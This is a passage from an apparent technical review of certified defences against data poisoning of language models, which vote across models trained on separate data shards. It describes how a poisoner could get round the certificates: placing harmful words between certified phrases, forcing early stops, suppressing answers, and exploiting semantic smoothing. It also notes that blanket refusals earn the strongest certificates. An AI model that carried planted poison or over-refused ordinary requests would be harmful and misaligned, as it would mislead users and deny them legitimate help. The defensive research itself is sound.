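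Certifying only the first token often doesn't settle whether the model will refuse or comply, because "I" can begin "I cannot" or "I can help with that". A base model still gave harmful responses about 14% of the time when they began with "I apologize", and much less often when they began with "I apologize, but I cannot". With run-offs, the average certified prefix is long enough to cover that whole phrase at k = 1, but at k = 5 it would end around "I apologize, but".

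Ghitu and Wicker attributed their stronger certificates for later phrases to the stock wording of refusals. Twenty models may begin a reply in many ways, but once they have all started to refuse, most of the remaining words are predictable. This matches Lyu and colleagues' finding that probabilities rise after the first few tokens. Ghitu and Wicker think training each model on a small shard strengthens the effect.

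A defender would want this on a harmful request, because an attacker would struggle to turn the later part of a refusal into something else. On a harmless request, however, it means the least useful answers get the strongest certificates. Twenty models that refused everything in the same words would get nearly perfect certificates. Ghitu and Wicker don't report how many responses were refusals or whether the prompts called for them, so the improvement in later phrases could reflect good safety training, excessive caution or both.

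A strongly certified phrase doesn't protect an uncertified phrase before it. Suppose the system assembles a response from separate drafts, and the votes certify the first and third phrases but not the second. The reader might get "I am sorry, but you", then five words chosen by the attacker, then "I can't help with that." Both certificates would be correct even though the words between the certified phrases were harmful.

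*ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request and write an explicit decision before it responds. The method is meant to resist harmful requests spread over several turns of a conversation, but it also suggests a way to make a short certificate more useful. Each shard model could write its own assessment and vote only on the decision. With just two options, the votes could not scatter as they do over the first word of an ordinary reply, and the margin rule would apply directly. But the certificate would cover only the decision. In *ShallowDefend*'s measurements, the trained and untrained models made increasingly similar predictions after the decision, so the training would do little to correct a response that went wrong later.

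### What a system can do when the certificate runs out

Suppose the vote certifies "You should clean the surface using" and then becomes close. The system could handle the rest of the reply in four ways.

| Response to the close vote | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Stop | "You should clean the surface using" |
| Abstain | No answer |
| Fall back | The certified opening, continued by a model that never saw the untrusted data |
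| Flag | The full reply, with every word after "using" marked as uncertified |

The simplest guarantee comes from stopping at the first token whose margin is below 2k + 1. If at most k shards are poisoned, every token output before that point is the one the vote would have produced with clean data. An attacker can still make the system stop early, because each poisoned shard can lower a margin by two. A token is therefore sure to appear only if it and all the tokens before it would have had margins of at least 4k + 1 on clean data. With 20 shards, even unanimous votes meet this condition only up to k = 4.

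Cutting a sentence short can also change its meaning. "This plant is edible only after long boiling" becomes dangerous if the output ends at "edible".

**Abstaining** avoids that danger by withholding the whole response unless the vote certifies all of it. This would leave few answers when certified prefixes are as short as those in the table. If the average is half a token, as it is at k = 9, at most 5% of responses can have a certified prefix of ten tokens or more. Abstaining is more practical for short outputs in a fixed format, such as the choice of a tool, where Ghitu and Wicker's 500 models usually agreed. An attacker who can't change an answer may still be able to suppress it by making the vote on one token too close to certify.

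**Falling back** to another model lets the system keep answering. The fallback could be the pretrained model without fine-tuning on the untrusted data. If the switch is permanent and the fallback model generates text without randomness, the attacker can influence only whether and when the switch happens. A response of up to 100 tokens then has at most 101 possible versions, one for each position where the fallback could take over and one where it never does. The system could instead return to voting when the margins recover, which would preserve more of what the shard models have learned. But the attacker could then choose between the vote's token and the fallback's at many points, and the number of possible versions would multiply as it does in RobustRAG.

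The fallback model lacks whatever the untrusted data taught. In the tool experiment, its accuracy would be 40% instead of 67%. The loss is more serious when the untrusted data is the safety training, as it was in the preference experiments. Qi and colleagues' results suggest that this matters less if the certified opening is a clear refusal, because even a base model usually continues one safely. But if the opening is "You should clean the surface using", the user would depend on the base model's knowledge of chemistry.

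Flagging leaves the decision to the user. This works for an employee who can look up the right account number before approving a money transfer. Someone who asks how to clean a kitchen may not know which part of the answer to doubt. If the system flags nearly every word after the first six, the flags don't help much. There is also a risk that users will take the unflagged words to be correct.

A system can also check uncertified text as it writes. About every 100 tokens, Zhang and colleagues' method copies the response so far, adds the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the system shows the refusal and stops. Otherwise, it discards the copy and continues the original response. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95% after 500 tokens of harmful text. A second version applies a simple classifier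 to the model's internal calculations at the same marker. It detected nearly all the harmful responses in models from several developers, at lengths of up to 2,500 tokens, and rarely interrupted harmless ones.

Neither version gives a proof, and a dangerous instruction can be much shorter than 100 tokens. But the shard models could do the check by vote, with each reading the same text and choosing to stop or continue. A margin of 2k + 1 would certify that models trained on clean data would have made the same decision about that text. This holds even if the attacker wrote part of the text, because by then it is a fixed input like any prompt. Ghitu and Wicker did not test such a vote, and it would still fail wherever the clean models make the same mistake.

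## What agreement at every token does to quality and speed

Protection against poisoning is of little use if the combined models write badly or take minutes to answer. Combining the models at every token can change what a response says, and it requires running all of them for each token.

### Two votes, two answers

Suppose someone asks 20 shard models whether to continue an experiment. Working alone, eight would write "No, stop", six would write "Yes, go" and six would write "Yes, but wait". The most common full answer is "No, stop", but if the models vote one token at a time, "Yes" wins the first vote by 12 to 8.

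The eight outvoted models must now continue from "Yes", which none of them would have written. The other 12 split evenly between "go" and "but", so the eight decide the outcome. If their predictions still favour caution, all eight may choose "but", and the answer becomes "Yes, but wait". If they mostly follow the text they are given, some may choose "go".

The token vote isn't necessarily worse than the vote on full answers here. Twelve of the 20 models would have said yes, but a vote on full answers splits that majority between two continuations. The token vote also has the stronger certificate. Its first margin is 4, which withstands one poisoned example, and if all eight other models choose "but", its second margin is 8. The vote on full answers is 8 to 6, so one captured shard can tie it. However, only six models would have given the answer that the token vote certifies.

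Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, showed a similar effect with probabilities. They gave GPT-2 two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the two sets of predictions to find people who fit both. They scored 200 completions by rescaling the product at every token, and again by multiplying the probabilities of whole completions and rescaling once. Compared with the whole-completion method, the token-by-token method gave too much probability to completions like "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". As a check, they scored the same completions after the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". Those scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the whole-completion scores and 0.090 with the token-by-token scores.

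Rescaling at every token makes vague text look better than it should. Suppose both prompts give "Sagan" a probability of 0.9 after "Carl", and after "a" both spread their probability evenly over the same ten words, one of which is "great". Multiplying the two prompts' probabilities gives 0.81 for "Sagan" and 0.01 for "great", a ratio of 81. Rescaling raises these products to about 0.99 and 0.1, which cuts the ratio to about ten.

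Chan and colleagues' remedy is to write many drafts at once, weight each by how well it fits the whole-response combination, and replace weak drafts with copies of strong ones. With enough drafts, this approaches the result of combining whole responses, but each extra draft adds computation. They report that rules favouring agreement, such as the product, consistently did better than averaging, but they combined different prompts or different model families, not models trained on separate shards.

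### Agreeing in different words

Combining two models can suppress a useful behaviour they share if they word it differently. Narang and colleagues tested this by training one model to end its answers with a line starting "Joke:" and another to use "Humor:". Under the minimum rule, only 5 of 128 responses ended with either label, because each model gave the other's label very little probability.

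Their remedy, semantic smoothing, looks a few tokens ahead before combining the predictions:

1. Each model writes four short continuations of up to six tokens.
2. An encoder, a separate program that turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, compares each continuation with those from the other models.
3. If two continuations are similar enough, each model raises the probability of the first token of the other's continuation.
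4. The system discards the continuations, rescales the predictions and applies the usual rule.

With smoothing, the minimum rule kept one of the two labels in 111 of 128 responses, and the base-relative rule did so in 77. Neither rule produced the opening words learned from only one source.

The test was easy, though, because the program reduced any continuation that began with a label to that label before comparing them, so the encoder only had to judge whether "joke" and "humor" were similar. The similarity threshold was 0.70, where 1 is a perfect match. A higher threshold could miss real agreement, and a lower one could match continuations that differ in an important word. Narang and colleagues acknowledge that richer differences in wording would require choosing the encoder and matching rule more carefully.

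Smoothing also weakens the minimum rule's protection. Without smoothing, a token's score before rescaling can never exceed a clean model's probability for that token. Suppose the text so far is "Clean it with bleach and", a clean model continues with "water in a spray bottle", and a corrupted one with "ammonia in a spray bottle". If the encoder rates the two continuations as similar, smoothing raises the clean model's probability for "ammonia". With the test's settings (two models, and clean continuations with a typical probability of 0.5 per token), it could rise from almost zero to about a half. Narang and colleagues did not test an attack that exploits this.

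### Combining models over long responses

The best evidence on long responses comes from ordinary published models rather than shard models. In *When to Ensemble*, Yun, Ki and colleagues (2025) compared averaging at every token with averaging only at selected tokens, using models that wrote out their reasoning before answering. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on competition mathematics (MATH500), school arithmetic (GSM8K) and general knowledge (MMLU-redux).

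| Models | Test | Better single model | Average at every token | Average at selected tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 74.8 | 59.6 | 77.4 |
| | GSM8K | 91.8 | 75.1 | 92.0 |
| | MMLU-redux | 76.9 | 73.4 | 77.8 |
| Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 54.0 | 55.6 |
| | GSM8K | 85.9 | 80.0 | 84.1 |
| | MMLU-redux | 69.3 | 68.9 | 69.7 |

The first pair did badly because the two models split words into tokens differently. If one model starts the name "Sofia" with the token "So", a model that treats "Sofia" as a single token has to continue from a fragment it rarely saw in training. It may then produce a corrupted character, and later tokens build on that mistake. When the same pair answered general knowledge questions without written reasoning, averaging did no harm.

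Yun and colleagues' method, SAFE, averages only when the preceding token ends where every model would also end a token and the models do not already clearly agree on the next one. They clearly agree when every model ranks the same token first, or when a token's average probability is above one half. In both cases the average would have picked that token anyway, so skipping the averaging saves time without changing the text.

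Only the condition about token boundaries therefore prevents errors, and it matters little for shard models, which usually start as copies of one model and divide text identically. For them, SAFE would produce nearly the same text as averaging at every token. (It also sharpens very flat averages, which added 0.8 points on MATH500 for the first pair.)

The second pair shows that averaging can still do harm when the models' tokens mostly match. The models split more than 99% of common English words into the same tokens, yet averaging at every token lowered the GSM8K score by almost six points. The comparison covered only words, so differences in how the models split numbers may explain part of the drop.

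Fu, Jiang and colleagues tested a closer parallel to shard models in *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (2026). They averaged OpenChat and Nous-Hermes, which have the same architecture and vocabulary but different training data. In one configuration, this raised accuracy by 1.3 to 5.5 percentage points over the better model on all four tests. Adding a third similar model brought no further improvement. However, each of these models had a full training set, while a shard model has only a fraction of one.

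In one test, Narang and colleagues trained models on separate shards, using five sources of bad medical advice and one source of good advice. All six sources also taught the models to end responses with a joke, so the share of responses that still did so roughly measures how much useful training survived.

| Method | Joke endings in medical answers | Joke endings in general answers |
|---|---|---|
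| One model trained on all the data | 280 of 320 | 154 of 160 |
| Minimum rule | 257 of 320 | 153 of 160 |
| Base-relative rule | 251 of 320 | 125 of 160 |

The minimum rule lost few joke endings, while the base-relative rule lost almost a fifth of those in general answers. Requiring more models to agree doesn't necessarily increase the loss much. In a separate trial with eight models, the minimum rule kept 117 of 128 joke endings, compared with 122 for a quorum of three. Models that gave the joke a low probability at the end of an answer usually spread the rest of the probability over many tokens rather than giving most of it to stopping, so "Joke:" could still score highest.

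A fixed ending is much easier to preserve than a correct chain of reasoning. None of these studies uses long reasoning tasks to compare shard models with a single model trained on all the data, so the loss in quality on such tasks is unknown.

### The cost of waiting

Most rules for combining models require a prediction from every model before choosing a token, and no model can start on the next token until that choice is made. The ideal figure of 0.3 seconds for running Ghitu and Wicker's 500 models in parallel excludes the time needed to exchange results.

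That time is considerable even with two or three models. Fu and colleagues measured tokens per second on H100 GPUs. They used OpenChat and Nous-Hermes for the two-model tests and added OpenHermes as the third model.

| Method | Two models | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Single model, for comparison | 54.8 | 54.7 |
| Average, models run one after another | 27.2 | 17.4 |
| Average, models run in parallel | 34.2 | 31.7 |
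| One randomly chosen model per token | 51.3 | 46.2 |

Even with three models running in parallel, the system ran at 58% of a single model's speed. On older RTX 3090 processors, running the models in parallel was slower than running them one after another. Voting would send less data than averaging, because each model sends only one token, but the system would still have to wait for the slowest model.

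The last row of the table relies on running only one model at each step. Choosing one of the 20 models at random and drawing a token from it gives each token exactly the same probability as drawing from the average of all 20. The chosen model must first process the tokens that the others have generated since it last ran, but it can do so in one pass, which takes about as long as generating a single token.

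The shortcut gives the same protection as a plain average. If one of the 20 models is corrupted, it still has a 5% share, generating about one token in 20 with no check from the others. The shortcut would also work for PMixED, which adjusts each shard model's prediction using only that prediction and the public model's. Generating each token would then require running at most one shard model and the public model. The shortcut doesn't work for votes, the minimum rule or quorums, because they compare the models' predictions for the same token.

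### Drafting ahead

Another way to save time is to have one model draft several tokens and the others check them all at once. A language model can read five tokens in one pass and make a prediction at each position, so the models need to exchange results only once per draft.

Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Ensemble*, adapted this technique from speculative decoding, which speeds up a large model by letting a small one draft for it. Let q(t) be the drafting model's probability for a token t, and r(t) the combined probability. The system accepts the drafted token with probability

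min(1, r(t) / q(t)).

After a rejection, the system discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the tokens whose probability is higher under the combination (r) than under the drafting model (q), in proportion to r − q. The finished text has exactly the same probabilities as ordinary combined sampling. For an average of two equally weighted models, the system accepts at least half of the drafted tokens, even if the models never give probability to the same token. When it accepts a whole draft, the checking model has already predicted the next token, which starts its own draft for the other model to check.

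With two or three models, this made weighted averaging 1.34 to 1.85 times as fast. SAFE uses five-token drafts in a similar way, and Yun and colleagues found that its speed on MATH500 was close to that of a single model. Neither group tested votes among 20 or more models.

Drafting should work for votes too. One shard model could write five tokens, and all 20 could then vote at each of the five positions. The system would keep the draft up to the first token that lost its vote, replace that token with the winner, and start a new draft from there. Every vote that counted would be based on the text that had won so far, so the margins and certificates would be the same as in an ordinary token vote. A poisoned drafter could slow the system down, but its draft couldn't change which tokens won. However, the certificate requires a clean model to cast the same vote however the draft is divided up,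 and small rounding differences between reading one token at a time and reading five at once could change a model's vote when its top two tokens are nearly tied.

Ghitu and Wicker propose votes on whole phrases partly to reduce delay. Drafting would save a similar number of exchanges while keeping token votes, so four models that predicted a different word at one position could still vote for the rest of the phrase. But it would reduce only the delay, since all 20 models would still have to process every token and the system would need memory for all of them.

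### Training one model on the agreed text

A defender can avoid running all the models for every query by using the combined models only once, to generate training data. Narang and colleagues' full method takes the prompts from all the suppliers' datasets, replaces the original responses with ones the combined models generate, and fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model on the result. Users then need only that new model, as PATE's users query only the student.

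The table compares the combined models with the new model in each test. For the animal preferences, the unwanted figure is the sum of the two animals' increases over the base model.

| Test and rule | Wanted behaviour: combined → new model | Unwanted behaviour: combined → new model |
|---|---|---|
| Different opening words, minimum | 305 → 301 of 320 | 0 → 0 of 320 |
| Animal preferences, base-relative | 88.3% → 86.2% | 1.56 → 0.55 points |
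| Identifying requests, one bad model in four, base-relative | 312 → 311 of 360 | 3 → 4 of 80 |
| The same, two bad models | 312 → 315 of 360 | 4 → 3 of 80 |
| The same, three bad models | 313 → 312 of 360 | 3 → 2 of 80 |
| Joke missing from one source, quorum of three | 104 → 115 of 128 | 0 → 0 of 128 |
| "Joke:" and "Humor:", smoothed minimum | 111 → 110 of 128 | 0 → 0 of 128 |
| Six models on separate shards, base-relative | 251 → 203 of 320 | 5 → 12 of 320 |

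In most tests, the new model behaved almost exactly like the combination. With the quorum, it did better than the combination, perhaps because fine-tuning strengthened an ending that most of its training responses shared. In the "Joke:" and "Humor:" test, three new models trained with different random seeds all scored 110.

The last row is the exception, and its models most resemble those in a sharded defence. The new model lost almost a fifth of the joke endings and gave bad medical advice in 12 answers instead of 5. Narang and colleagues caution that the training may not be the only cause, because the software and model versions were not identical for the two sets of results. Still, good results with closely related models may not carry over to models trained on separate data.

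### Can the new model inherit a certificate?

The new model answers alone, without voting, but under strict conditions the votes that produced its training data could still protect it. Suppose the defender supplies the prompts, the shard models write the responses by vote, and every token of every response, including the end marker, has a margin of at least 2k + 1. Then no attack with up to k poisoned examples can change the new training set. If the attacker also can't affect the base model or the rest of the training, and the training is deterministic, the new model has exactly the same parameters as it would with clean shards. It would then be stable on every prompt, for responses of any length.

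Certifying every response in full is difficult. A single uncertified token breaks the proof, because nothing then guarantees that the new model stays the same. A set of 1,000 responses with 100 tokens each depends on 100,000 votes. If each vote independently had a 99.99% chance of a wide enough margin, the chance that all of them had one would be about one in 22,000. In Ghitu and Wicker's tests with run-offs, certified openings averaged only about eight tokens at k = 1.

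Leaving out the uncertified responses doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can influence which responses remain by changing the margins. Cutting each response off where its certificate ends fails for the same reason. Narang and colleagues' procedure also takes its prompts from the suppliers, so an attacker can change the new training set without winning any votes.

Short answers in a fixed format are more promising. The median radius for the tool calls was 249, but the new model would be only as well protected as its least protected training response, whose radius could be far below the median.

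A privacy guarantee passes to a new model much more easily, because anything computed from differentially private text without using other private data keeps the same guarantee. If Amin and colleagues' method produces a training set with a total ε of 1, one poisoned text can make any behaviour of the new model at most about 2.7 times as likely, plus the small allowance δ. But for the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' attack, the limit is too loose to guarantee anything.
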